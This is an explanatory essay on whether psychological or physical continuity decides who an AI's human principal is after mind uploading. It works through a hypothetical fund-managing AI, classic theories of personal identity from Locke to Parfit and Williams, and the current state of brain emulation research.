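# Psychological versus physical continuity as tests for whether an AI's human principal persists through uploading

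## An AI's principal and the problem uploading poses

An AI system that acts for one particular person needs a rule for who counts as that person tomorrow or in thirty years. This is a practical version of the philosophical problem of personal identity, which is what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. In ordinary life almost any sensible rule gives the right answer, because a person's body, memories and social position stay together. Mind uploading, the copying of a mind from a brain to a computer, would separate them. Nobody has uploaded a human being, but if someone did, the main theories of personal identity would imply different answers about who may instruct the AI afterwards.

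In a hypothetical case, Ada runs a research fund and an AI manages it for her. The AI reads applications, pays out grants and moves money between accounts, under a standing instruction to do what Ada tells it. One of three things then happens.

- A laboratory scans Ada's brain and starts a computer emulation of it. Ada goes home unharmed. That evening she and the emulation both write to the AI, each signing as Ada, one to approve a large grant and the other to stop it.
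- The laboratory scans Ada's brain, and the scan destroys it. Only the emulation writes to the AI.
- Nobody scans anything. An illness takes the last ten years of Ada's memories, including the founding of the fund, and she writes to ask what this program is and why it has access to her money.

Ada is the AI's *principal*, the person whose instructions and interests it should act on. Her *authority* is her standing to instruct, correct or stop the AI. The scientists who apply to the fund have interests the AI should weigh, but none of them has the authority to tell it to shut down. An *upload* is a running computer emulation derived from a particular person's brain. A *nondestructive scan* produces an upload and leaves the original person alive, while in *destructive uploading* the scan destroys the brain and only the upload remains.

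### What the instruction refers to

In the instruction "do what Ada says", the name "Ada" is a pointer to one thing in the AI's model of the world, which the AI uses to explain and predict what it observes. When a message arrives, the AI has to work out who sent it and then decide whether the sender is the thing the name points to. The second step is normally trivial.

Over the years, the AI has observed a living body with a certain face and voice, and one brain inside it. It has also observed someone who remembers last month's decisions and has settled views about which research deserves money, a life story that Ada tells and that her colleagues and her bank accept, and a set of passwords. These have always appeared together, so "Ada" might mean the organism, the brain, the memories and character, the subject of the life story, or whoever can produce the passwords. Each reading fits what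 the AI has observed.

A little probability theory makes the difficulty exact. Let D stand for everything the AI has observed, and let H₁ and H₂ be two readings of "Ada", say the organism and the memories. Bayes' rule gives

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

If both readings fit every past observation equally well, the ratio in the first bracket is 1. The AI therefore keeps its initial preference between the two readings, and another ten years of the same kind of data would not change it.

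General knowledge does remove some candidates. People steal passwords, and nobody thinks that the thief becomes the account holder. People also lose their memories, and an AI that has learned from human writing will have met plenty of families and doctors who went on treating an amnesiac as the same person. That is some help with Ada's illness. It is much less help with her scan, since no family or court has yet had to deal with an upload. Nor would more facts about the scan settle the matter: the AI could have a complete log of what the laboratory did, minute by minute, and still not know which later being its instruction means. (Alignment researchers speak of an "ontological crisis" in a related situation, where an agent's improved model of the world no longer contains the things that its goal mentions.)

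### Three distinctions about being the same

The word "same" covers several relations, and an AI that mixed them up could obey the wrong party for a bad reason.

*Numerical identity* means being one and the same thing, while exact similarity, or qualitative identity, means having all the same qualities. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who duplicates him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation as Chalmers and, on his view, the same conscious states. But if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still die. Having the same organisation is therefore not enough for being the same person, so a flawless upload of Ada could still be someone other than Ada.

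The argument does not show that the upload *is* someone else. Unlike Chalmers's twin, which matches him only by chance, Ada's upload has its memories and intentions because she had them, and some theories of identity give that causal link great weight. Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person could survive destructive uploading, but says he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it.

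Everyday talk about character causes another confusion. After her illness, Ada's friends may say that she is no longer the same person. They mean that she has changed in some important way, and they assume she still exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* separates this *characterization question*, about which properties make someone the person she is, from the *persistence question*, about what it takes for her to continue to exist. Ada's AI has to deal with the persistence question first, because whether she has become more cautious or less generous matters to it only if she still exists.

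Philosophers often ask when a person at one time and a person at another are one and the same person. Suppose that Ada's illness had left her in an irreversible vegetative state. On the usual definitions, which require certain mental abilities, the patient would not count as a person, so a rule about "later persons" would not apply to her. The broader question is which later *being*, person or not, is Ada. An AI with duties to Ada's welfare as well as to her instructions would need to ask the broader question, because a patient who can give no orders may still be the woman whose interests it ought to protect.

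Philosophers have given three main kinds of answer to the question of what it takes for a person to persist. Psychological-continuity views hold that a person persists as the later being who inherits her mental features, such as memories, beliefs and preferences. Brute-physical views hold that she persists as the same body or the same organism, whatever happens to her mind. Anticriterialists deny that any informative conditions are both necessary and sufficient for persistence. If they are right, nobody could write a complete rule for Ada's survival into her AI, though the AI could still treat mental and physical continuity as evidence of it.

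A *criterion* of identity is what being the same person consists in, while *evidence* helps someone find out whether the criterion is met. The encyclopedia's example is fingerprints. A court may rightly conclude from matching prints that the defendant is the culprit, but he could have lost all his fingers and still been the same man, and someone else could have had identical prints.

Evidence of identity can also conflict. In a case that goes back to the philosopher Bernard Williams, someone replaces Charlie's memories with accurate memories of the life of Guy Fawkes, the seventeenth-century conspirator. The memories are evidence that Fawkes has come back, while the body is evidence that Charlie is still there with new memories. Further checking can't settle the question, because the two sides can agree on every observable fact and still disagree about whether memory or the body determines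 who someone is.

Ada's AI would face the same problem in its ordinary security checks. A question about a private conversation from last spring used to be a good test because only Ada knew the answer, but an accurate upload would know it too. Ada after her amnesia would not, although she would pass a fingerprint check, which the upload could never take. When a fraudster imitates Ada's voice, the AI has a problem of evidence, because it knows what it is looking for but is being deceived. Ada's upload can truthfully state where it came from and what it remembers, and the AI will still need a criterion to decide whether it is Ada.

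### Consciousness as a separate question

People often ask whether an upload would be conscious, meaning whether there would be anything it is like to be one. Chalmers separates this question from whether the upload would be the same person as the original. Biological theorists of consciousness hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious, while functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough, whether the system is made of neurons or silicon.

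Chalmers sides with the functionalists. In his main argument, tiny devices gradually replace a person's neurons, each reproducing the input and output of the cell it replaces, so that the person's behaviour never changes. Consciousness might vanish at a single step, but it is hard to believe that one neuron could make all the difference. It might fade instead, but then at some stage the person would have lost much of her experience while sincerely reporting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that consciousness stays throughout, and infers that a full upload would also be conscious. He openly assumes that a computer can reproduce what the brain's components do. A biological theorist can also simply accept the strange middle stage, so the argument shifts the burden of proof more than it settles the question.

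Showing that an upload is conscious would not settle whether it is the original person, since Chalmers's twin is conscious without being Chalmers. But if an upload had no experience at all, then arguably the original person could not have survived as that upload, and theories of identity that otherwise disagree would have little left to disagree about. From here on, Ada's upload is therefore assumed to be both accurate and conscious unless the text says otherwise.

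### The state of brain emulation

No one can make such an upload today. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the most thorough recent survey of the field, is technical and sets aside questions of consciousness and of whether a personality would survive, but its distinction between simulation and emulation matters for Ada. A *simulation* matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes that produced them. An *emulation* matches the outputs by carrying out the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may copy the writer's style and opinions well, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.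 By this standard, a chatbot trained on Ada's e-mails would be a simulation of her, however convincing her colleagues found it.

To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity, and a working model that fits both. Mapping individual synapses destroys the brain. Technicians chemically fix it after death, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the slices with electron microscopes. Software then traces the neurons, and people correct its mistakes. The largest piece of human brain mapped this way is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of an entire human brain would take up at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

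Recording neural activity is further behind. No team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The closest attempts have covered about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, for minutes or hours at a time.

In March 2026, Michael Andregg (2026) announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, had combined the wiring diagram of a fly's brain with a simple model of how neurons fire and used the result to control a simulated body. He reported 91% "behavior accuracy", but also said that the model has no rules for plasticity, the process by which connections change with experience, and that the fly cannot form long-term memories. An upload of Ada with that defect might know everything she knew on the day of the scan but forget each new decision soon after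 making it.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more cautious than the company's announcement. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and it exchanges signals with the virtual body every 15 milliseconds. But only a handful of its output neurons steer the body, through walking controllers already trained to imitate real flies. The simulated visual system has little effect on the fly's behavior, and the model largely lacks hunger, arousal, hormones and learning.

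*No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a response from the brain emulation nonprofit Carboncopies, rejected the label "uploaded" and asked the field to agree on criteria for success. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, replied with an experiment. Brunton's team posted it two weeks after the announcement, according to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. *The digital sphinx* describes a model that joins a worm's nervous system to a fly's body. The team took a network with the wiring of the worm's 302 neurons and trained additional layers, by trial and error with rewards, to turn the network's activity into leg movements, and the fly's body walked.

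A reviewer for the journal *eLife* took this as clearly showing that matching outputs does not mean the inner dynamics match. The same reviewer doubted that the model was as meaningless as its makers intended, since worm circuits also generate rhythms, which walking requires. Another wanted the obvious control, a random network in place of the worm's. Eon built its fly differently, choosing by hand how brain signals map onto movement, so the sphinx does not directly refute it. The warning still applies to people. Writing and deciding like Ada would not be enough to show that an upload reproduces what went on in her brain.

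The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a Stanford University plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 living volunteers over five years, or some 140 hours each. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the team will train one predictive model across many subjects to forecast how human brains respond to sights, tasks, illnesses and treatments. The phrase "digital twin" could therefore mislead, because even if Ada volunteered for all her hours, the result would not be an upload of her. The team hypothesises that a model which has to match detailed recordings from outside the skull, along with rich behaviour, might recover activity at a finer resolution than the recordings themselves. This bears on nondestructive scanning, but the team has yet to test it. For now,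 the only methods that reach individual synapses require a dead brain, so destructive uploading is the nearer of Ada's two scans.

The Allen Institute, a research organisation that had a scientist among the 2025 survey's contributors, described human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". Progress will probably be uneven. Automated tracing has already helped cut the cost of reconstructing a neuron from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work, and better AI should cut it further. But recording the activity of every cell in a living mammalian brain faces physical limits that cheaper tracing won't remove, so Zanichelli and colleagues expect researchers to have to infer much of a large brain's activity from its structure, which no one yet knows how to do reliably.

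## Psychological continuity

Most philosophers who have written about personal identity since the early twentieth century hold some version of the view that a person goes where her mental life goes. To see its appeal, suppose surgeons moved Ada's brain into another woman's head, and her memories and character went with it. The patient would wake up certain that she was Ada. She would know which grants the fund paid last month and why Ada turned the others down, and it is hard to believe that she would be wrong about who she was. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is not easy to turn this thought into an attractive account of what it takes to persist. What the view implies about uploads depends on details that philosophers have worked on for three centuries.

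### Locke's definition of a person

John Locke gave the view its first systematic form in *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter he added to the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694 (book II, chapter 27). He argued that what keeps a thing the same depends on what kind of thing it is. A lump of matter stays the same lump only while it keeps the same atoms, but an oak can replace its matter and remain the same oak because a single life continues through the changing parts. Locke treated the human animal, which he called the "man", in the same way as the oak. A *person*, however, is a being that can reason and reflect, and that can recognise itself, through consciousness, as the same thinker at different times and places. On Locke's account, a person's identity therefore extends exactly as far back as her consciousness does.

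In Locke's best-known example, the soul of a prince enters the body of a cobbler, whose own soul has just left, and brings with it the consciousness of the prince's past life. Locke thought everyone would see that the result was the same person as the prince, accountable only for what the prince had done, though the neighbours would call him the same man as the cobbler. The soul itself matters little to this judgment. Locke allowed that one person might pass from one thinking substance to another if the consciousness passed too, and he denied that someone with Socrates's soul but none of his consciousness would be Socrates. If it does not matter what carries the mind, a computer might be able to carry it.

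Locke also called "person" a forensic term, meaning one that assigns actions, and the credit or blame for them, to agents who can follow a law. If Socrates awake had never been conscious of what Socrates asleep had thought, then punishing the waking man for it would be like punishing one twin for what the other did. This is a large part of the view's strength. People ask who someone is mainly when they want to know who made a promise, who owes a debt or who may change a plan, and a mind that remembers making the plan and still holds the intention looks like the right party to ask. An AI with a standing instruction asks for much the same reason. (The clergyman Edmund Law, who defended Locke in 1769, went further and took a person to be a quality that makes a human being accountable, and so not a separate thing at all.)

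Locke could not rule out that one thinking being might seem to remember doing something that another being had done. It would then be punished for someone else's crime, and Locke could only trust that God, being good, would not allow so "fatal" an error. A laboratory that copied a fraudster's brain might create a being that clearly recalled committing fraud, though it would be unsettled whether it had done so.

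Under the *memory criterion*, a past being is Ada if and only if Ada can now remember an experience that being had. Textbooks often attribute this criterion to Locke, but it is doubtful that he held it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* sets out several rival readings. Margaret Atherton notes that Locke discusses forgetting at length, and takes his "consciousness" to be a single continuing centre of thought, much as an animal has a single continuing life. Kenneth Winkler holds that a Lockean person extends to whatever acts she finds herself taking as her own, and that she cannot choose which acts these are. Shelley Weinberg finds two senses of "consciousness" in Locke, a momentary awareness of oneself and an ongoing consciousness that fills the gaps between such moments. In support of the textbook reading, Locke did write that a man who has permanently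 lost all memory of part of his life is still the same man, but may not be the same person who lived it. The modern theory of psychological continuity developed in response to the memory criterion's failures.

### Repairs to the memory criterion

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid published the most famous objection to the memory criterion in 1785. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy standard and still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the flogging. By the memory criterion, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. That is impossible because identity, unlike memory, is transitive, which means that if C is B and B is A, then C is A.

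The usual reply replaces direct memory with chains of memory. The general counts as the boy because he remembers experiences the officer had when the officer still remembered the boy's. The University of Notre Dame's *Psychological continuity, spectrum arguments, & the possibility of uploading*, a set of lecture slides, compares the change to moving from "parent" to "ancestor". A grandmother is her grandchild's ancestor though not the child's parent, and an ancestor of an ancestor is always an ancestor. The change removes the contradiction but conflicts somewhat with Locke's motive. He thought it unjust to punish people for acts they could not bring to consciousness, and the chain makes the general answerable for robbing an orchard when he has no memory of it.

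Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, argued in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736) that consciousness of personal identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity". People sometimes seem to remember things they never did. If a stranger writes to Ada's AI and says she vividly remembers founding the fund, her impressions are genuine memories only if she did found it, and so only if she is Ada. The AI would have to know who she was before it could tell whether she remembered anything, so memory cannot be what makes her Ada.

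Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, answered with a weaker notion than memory. A person *quasi-remembers* an event if her present state of mind corresponds to someone's past experience of that event and was caused by that experience in an appropriate way. Ordinary remembering also requires that the experience was her own. Every quasi-memory is currently also a memory, because nobody can yet transfer experiences between people. But the definition of quasi-memory does not mention sameness of person, so a theorist can use it to define personal identity without circularity.

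The weaker notion also gives up a guarantee that memory provides. A man who accurately remembers hearing John shout at a rally could still be wrong about who shouted, since it might have been John's twin, but if he accurately remembers shouting himself, he cannot be wrong about who did it. Shoemaker saw that quasi-memory might not carry this guarantee. As *A Defence of Quasi-Memory* (2006) makes explicit, a man who quasi-remembers shouting can infer only that somebody shouted, and he needs further information to find out whether it was him. Ada's upload would be in the same position. It could have a vivid and accurate impression of founding the fund, causally traceable through the scan to the founding itself, and still wonder whether it was the founder.

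Butler and Reid concluded, more radically, that personal identity is simple and that nobody can define it in other terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*, Reid thought that remembering a graduation is first-hand evidence of having been there, but is not what having been there consists in. Butler did accept a looser sense of sameness. A man who swears that the same tree has stood in a field for fifty years means that it is the same for the purposes of property and ordinary life, even if it has not kept a single particle. Butler refused to apply this looser sense to persons, whose identity he thought required the same substance throughout. An AI that manages money might have less reason than Butler to reject the looser sense for its principal.

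Dreamless sleep is a problem for the memory criterion even when it allows for chains of memories and quasi-memory. When Ada sleeps without dreaming at three in the morning, she recalls nothing, and she will later have nothing from that hour to recall, so no chain of memories includes it. The criterion therefore implies that the woman in her bed at that hour is someone else.

In later work Shoemaker replaced memory with causal dependence between mental states in general. A later being is psychologically connected with Ada as she is now if its mental states are as they are in large part because of her present ones. One example is an experience that causes a memory, and another is a belief that persists. Ada believes that small grants do more good than large ones, and she goes on believing it all night because the belief she had at three helps to cause the belief she has at four. Leibniz had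 come close to this idea in his reply to Locke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke on Personal Identity* includes his remark that each thought leaves some trace which mingles with the thoughts that follow.

### Connectedness and continuity

Derek Parfit turned these repairs into the definitions that most writers now use. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he defines *psychological connectedness* as the existence of particular direct psychological connections. A memory connects a person with the one who had the experience, and an act connects her with the one who formed the intention to do it. (University of Kentucky course notes on Parfit call this intention a "quasi-intention", for the same reason that Shoemaker spoke of quasi-memory.) Lasting beliefs, desires and character traits are connections too. Connectedness comes in degrees because there can be many connections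 or few.

Connectedness is *strong* if the number of direct connections over a day is at least half the number that hold every day in the life of nearly every actual person. *Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

A simplified example shows how far the two relations can separate. Divide Ada's life into equal steps. At each stage she has a full stock of memories, beliefs, intentions and traits, 90% of which survive to the next stage, while new ones replace the rest. Let half of a full stock be the threshold for strong connectedness. If lost items never return, and old items are as likely to disappear as recent ones, the share of her original stock that remains after n steps is

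0.9ⁿ.

The share of the original stock that remains is 81% after two steps, 59% after five, 53% after six and 48% after seven. At the seventh step, Ada is no longer strongly connected with the woman she was at the start, but she is still continuous with her because each step preserves 90% of the stock from the step before. This continuity still holds after 44 steps, when less than 1% of the original stock is left.

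If only 40% of Ada's stock survived a single step, the chain would break at that point. Ten ordinary steps would not break it, even though they would leave her with less (about 35%). Parfit's threshold limits how fast a person may change but not how much. This fits ordinary life, in which an old woman may share very little with the girl she was, but it also means that a theorist who cares how much of Ada is left, perhaps because the AI's instruction depended on her particular judgment, should look at connectedness as well as continuity.

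Parfit did not think anyone could define precisely how much connectedness is enough. He tested the idea of psychological continuity with a series of cases, which the University of Notre Dame slides reproduce. A surgeon is about to cause a prisoner severe pain. He explains that during the pain he will erase the prisoner's memories, then supply apparent memories of Napoleon's life, and finally give him Napoleon's character. None of this seems to give the prisoner a reason to fear the pain less. He apparently expects to be there, suffering, after every psychological connection has gone. If he is right, psychological continuity is not necessary for survival.

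A psychological theorist can reply that the prisoner ceases to exist at some point as he loses his memories. The theorist must then accept either an exact percentage of lost memories at which this happens, which is hard to believe, or a range of cases in which it is neither true nor false that he survives. The slides compare this to a professor whose bank balance grows by one cent a second. He ends up rich, but nobody expects to find the second at which he became rich. Physical theories face the same problem when scientists replace a body's cells with exact duplicates, 1% in one case and 99% in another, so the problem is no reason to prefer them. Parfit combined the two series and concluded that, in the middle cases, the question "will that person be me?" has no answer. An AI would still have to decide whether to obey the resulting person. Its designers could choose a threshold, but they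 could not claim that it was the correct one.

### The right kind of cause

As Parfit states the psychological view, a later person is the same person as an earlier one if and only if the later person is psychologically continuous with the earlier one, this continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched to include someone else.

Parfit distinguished three versions of the causal clause. The *narrow* version requires the normal cause, which for a human being is the continued existence of the same brain. The *wide* version allows any reliable cause, and the *widest* allows any cause at all. If we set branching aside, the three versions classify a person's possible successors as follows.

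| How the later mind came about | Normal cause only | Any reliable cause | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | qualifies | qualifies | qualifies |
| Transplant of the living brain | qualifies | qualifies | qualifies |
| Accurate upload from a scanner that nearly always works | does not qualify | qualifies | qualifies |
| Accurate upload from a scanner that nearly always fails | does not qualify | does not qualify | qualifies |
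| Exact duplicate that arose by chance | does not qualify | does not qualify | does not qualify |

The chance duplicate, like Chalmers's twin, fails on every version because it has no causal link to the person. Both uploads have the person's memories, beliefs and character because she had them. Yet on the narrow version no upload could be her, however well it remembered her childhood, and a theory about brains would give the same verdict. Two philosophers could therefore both believe in psychological continuity and disagree about every upload. An AI's instructions would have to specify what kind of causal link is required, not just that the continuity is psychological, for it to know which philosopher to follow.

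Philosophers usually argue about the clause through a case called brain-state transfer. A machine records everything in Ada's brain, wipes it, and imposes the same mental contents on another woman's brain, whose own contents it also wipes. The woman who wakes up has inherited Ada's mind, but in an unusual way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shoemaker held that a person could move from one organism to another in this way, while Peter Unger held that she could not. Both defend psychological views, but Unger thinks something physically continuous has to sustain a person's basic mental capacities the whole time, and a transfer moves only information. An upload is a brain-state transfer to a computer instead of another brain.

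Parfit argued for a generous clause using the example of artificial eyes. Suppose a device sends the optic nerve the same signals as a healthy eye, giving a blind woman accurate visual experiences. Even if their abnormal cause means that she does not really see, what she has is just as good as sight. Parfit thought that psychological continuity with an abnormal cause was likewise just as good as continuity with a normal one. The comparison is persuasive about the value of the result, but a follower of Unger could accept all of it and still deny that something as good as Ada is Ada herself.

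In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Mark Walker challenges the view that a person needs the same body to persist. He imagines that aliens have always replaced each sleeper's body with a perfect replica and vaporised the old one, to protect humanity from a deadly radiation. One day scientists find out. If a person needs the same body, everyone alive is less than a day old. Walker thinks hardly anybody would draw that conclusion. People would go on looking after their children and using their driving licences, and teachers would still believe they had their degrees.

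Walker is probably right about how people would behave, but it is less clear what their behaviour proves. They might keep the licences for convenience, whatever they thought had happened in the night. His replicas are also flesh and blood. To extend the argument to computers, he relies on what he calls the equivalency thesis, the claim that if a person can survive a move from one carbon body to another, she can survive a move from carbon to silicon. Someone who thinks a person needs living tissue, but not any particular piece of it, could accept that she survives the nightly replication but not the upload.

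Walker also makes a legal argument, which returns to Locke's forensic concern. McCoy wants to kill Hatfield and believes that he himself would survive replication. If the law counts a replica as a new person, McCoy can commit the murder, step into a machine that destroys his body and makes another, and leave as a man with no criminal past. If the law uses psychological continuity, the replica answers for the crime and McCoy gains nothing from the scheme. Walker offers this as a way to choose a public rule when the metaphysical arguments are evenly balanced, and that modest claim is fairly strong. The argument does not show that the replica is McCoy, since a legislature could make replicas liable for their originals' crimes without deciding whether they are the same person, much as a company can inherit the debts of a firm it buys.

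The more serious disagreement among theorists is over whether psychological continuity requires the living brain. Whether its cause must be reliable, or can be any cause at all, matters less. If a scanner ruins nine scans in ten, that is an excellent reason to check an upload carefully before trusting it. But if a complete check shows that the upload is accurate, it is difficult to see why nine failures with other people's brains should bear on who this one is. Reliability looks more like evidence of continuity than part of continuity itself.

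### Fission

Locke imagined one consciousness acting in two bodies by turns. He counted this as one person, just as a man is the same man in two suits of clothes. If both bodies are awake at once, one person has two later continuers. This is called *fission*, and it is the hardest problem for the psychological view.

The standard case involves surgery rather than computers. Surgeons sometimes remove one of a patient's cerebral hemispheres to treat severe epilepsy, and the patient survives. The idea that each hemisphere might support a mind by itself also has an experimental basis. Parfit wrote in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* that "split-brain" patients first drew him into philosophy. Tests on these patients relied on the fact that each hemisphere controls one arm and receives one half of the visual field.

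Now suppose that surgeons destroy one of Ada's hemispheres and transplant the other into an empty head, and that enough of her memory and character goes with it. On any psychological view the recipient is Ada. Unger can agree, since living tissue has carried her mind throughout. Next suppose that they transplant both hemispheres, into two heads. The recipients, whom philosophers call Lefty and Righty, are each continuous with Ada in exactly the way that was good enough before. If continuity is sufficient for identity, then

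Ada = Lefty and Ada = Righty, so Lefty = Righty.

But Lefty may be asleep in Leeds while Righty signs a contract in Lima. They are two people, and one thing cannot be identical with two. A strict causal clause does not solve this problem, because both recipients have a piece of the original brain. Uploading would only increase the number of possible successors, since a laboratory could run any number of copies of a file, while a brain has just two hemispheres.

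Most psychological theorists respond with the *non-branching condition*. A later being is Ada only if she is continuous with Ada and nobody else at that time is. Neither Lefty nor Righty meets the condition, so when the surgeons divide her brain, Ada ceases to exist and two new people begin to exist. The condition is not circular, since one can count the people present at one moment without knowing which earlier person any of them was.

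The non-branching condition still has odd consequences. Ada survives if one hemisphere is transplanted successfully, but not if both are. Lefty would therefore have been Ada if the other hemisphere had been destroyed, even though Lefty's own brain and memories would have been the same. For a theorist who also accepts brain-state transfer, copying someone's complete brain state into another brain would kill the original person without touching her, so Ada would not survive her nondestructive scan. A theorist who requires continuity to have its normal cause avoids that last result, because she does not count the copy as a continuer. Parfit kept the condition and concluded that identity is not what matters in survival.

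In 1976, David Lewis kept continuity as the test but gave up the assumption that only one person went into the operating theatre. On this *multiple-occupancy* view, Lefty and Righty both existed all along, so nobody dies in the operation and no one thing is identical with two. Lewis took a person to be made up of temporal parts, as a football match is made up of a first half and a second half. Lefty and Righty share all their temporal parts before the operation and have different ones afterwards.

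The account counts people in a strange way. How many people sat in Ada's chair last Tuesday depends on whether surgeons divide her brain next year, and if they do, not even the people in the chair could have told that there were two of them. The account also relies on temporal parts, which many metaphysicians reject. And it would not help an AI choose between rival messages. If Ada set up the fund's standing instruction before the operation, then Lefty and Righty both set it up, and the name "Ada" in it never referred to just one of them.

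Walker distinguishes two senses of "same". Twenty printed occurrences of "the" are twenty *tokens* of one *type*. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is also a token, and if it burned after someone had copied it faithfully, the play would survive. Walker thinks a person is like a play in this respect. An upload is a new token, so it is not numerically identical to the original, but it preserves the type, and several uploads could do so at once without contradiction. The analogy works best at the moment of copying. Two copies of *Hamlet* still have the same words a century later, whereas Lefty and Righty start forming different memories and intentions as soon as they wake up. Within a year they may want different things from the fund, and neither will exactly match the type they shared.

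## Physical and biological continuity

A laboratory that can copy Ada's memories once can copy them many times, so psychological theories need a rule about branching. If someone built an exact duplicate of her body, though, nobody would think that her own body had moved or multiplied. Physical theories of identity start from this difference between memories and bodies. They hold that Ada is a material thing and exists for as long as that thing does, whatever happens to her memories.

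Much everyday experience supports the view. Ada appears to be the same size and weight as the human animal in her chair, and when the animal catches a cold, she has one. In every actual case where people judge that someone has survived, a human organism has survived too. An ultrasound picture of a twelve-week-old fetus seems to show something that will be born, learn to speak and grow up. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no adult is at all psychologically continuous with a fetus of that age, so psychological theories conflict with the thought that Ada was once such a fetus. They face a similar problem at the end of life. If Ada fell into an irreversible vegetative state, her family would probably think they were visiting Ada, not a living thing that had taken her place.

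### Organism, body and brain

Physical theorists disagree about which material thing Ada is. Eric Olson, Paul Snowdon and Peter van Inwagen hold that she is a biological organism, a view known as *animalism*. Olson (2015), in *What Does it Mean to Say That We Are Animals?*, stresses that animalism is a claim about what people are, which by itself leaves open what they need to persist. *Strong animalism* adds, among other things, that animals persist through some physical continuity that does not involve psychology. Van Inwagen takes this to be the continuation of a single biological life, much as Locke did for the oak.

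A bodily criterion requires the same body, and it can differ from the organism view on whether a person still exists after death. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* distinguishes animalists who think that people are essentially *living* organisms from those who think that people are essentially organisms, alive or not. If life is essential, Ada ceases to exist when her vital functions stop. If it isn't, her corpse is still Ada, and her AI's principal still exists but can no longer send it messages.

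Other accounts base a person's persistence on the brain. Parfit's statement of the physical criterion requires that the later person have enough of the earlier person's brain for it to be the brain of a living person, and that nobody else also have enough of it. Jeff McMahan's *embodied mind* theory requires that enough of the same brain keep functioning to be capable of producing consciousness. Ada could meet this condition even if she lost every memory and trait. But she could not meet it in an irreversible vegetative state, and she did not meet it as a twelve-week-old fetus, so McMahan's theory loses some of the support that animalism gets from everyday beliefs.

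Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, thinks this focus on the brain is a mistake, because people love and recognise one another as whole bodies, including by how someone holds a knife or sips tea, and the brain is one organ among others that a person uses. Hauskeller grants that brain damage impairs the mind, but compares the brain to a window. Painting a window black stops someone seeing out, but this does not show that the window produced her sight. The comparison allows that the brain may not produce the mind, but gives little reason to believe this.

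The theories have different implications for a transplant of the cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, which handles most thinking and remembering. Suppose surgeons move Ada's cerebrum into the empty skull of a woman called Beth. They leave Ada's brainstem in place, and her body goes on breathing. According to McMahan's theory, Ada wakes up in Beth's body. According to the organism and body theories, Ada stays where she was, without a cerebrum, and Beth has received a new organ along with false memories of running a research fund.

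| Candidate | Same living organism | Same body, living or dead | Same brain, capable of consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetus at twelve weeks | Ada | Ada | not yet Ada |
| Patient in an irreversible vegetative state | Ada | Ada | no longer Ada |
| Corpse | no longer Ada | Ada | no longer Ada |
| Woman who receives Ada's cerebrum | not Ada | not Ada | Ada |
| Upload made from a scan | not Ada | not Ada | not Ada |

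The organism theory gives a less certain answer if the surgeons move the whole brain, including the brainstem. Van Inwagen thinks that a detached whole brain would be an organism, though a badly mutilated one, in which case Ada would go with it. Olson notes that others dispute this, but a cerebrum alone is clearly not an organism.

### Williams's two arguments

Bernard Williams gave two quite different arguments for bodily continuity. One comes from a 1956–7 paper, reprinted in *Problems of the Self* (Williams, 1973), which introduced the case of Charles, a man who wakes up one morning with memories of Guy Fawkes's life. If this could happen to Charles, it could also happen to his brother Robert at the same time. They cannot both be Fawkes, since Fawkes would then be in two places at once and Charles would be Robert. Nothing favours one brother over the other, so it is best to say that both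 have become very like Fawkes. Charles has the same relation to Fawkes whether or not Robert changes, so Williams concludes that Charles has only become like Fawkes even when he changes alone.

Williams conceded that the last step is not a proof, because a difference in numbers might justify a difference in description, as defenders of the non-branching condition think it does. His underlying point was about the distinction between identity and exact similarity. Two men can live in the same house or in exactly similar houses, and the difference is clear because a house has a path through space and time. Character has no such path, so having the same character as Fawkes is just having one exactly like his. Williams thought that without the body, nothing distinguishes being Fawkes from being a perfect imitation of him.

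A critic can object that bodies might split too, as an amoeba does. Williams replied that a complete trace of a body's path would reveal any split. For example, an investigator would trace a billiard ball's path to find out whether it is the one that stood on a certain spot at the start of the game. Comparing Charles's memories with a biography of Fawkes, however, would never reveal that Robert existed. Similarly, Ada's AI could question an upload for hours without learning whether another copy was running.

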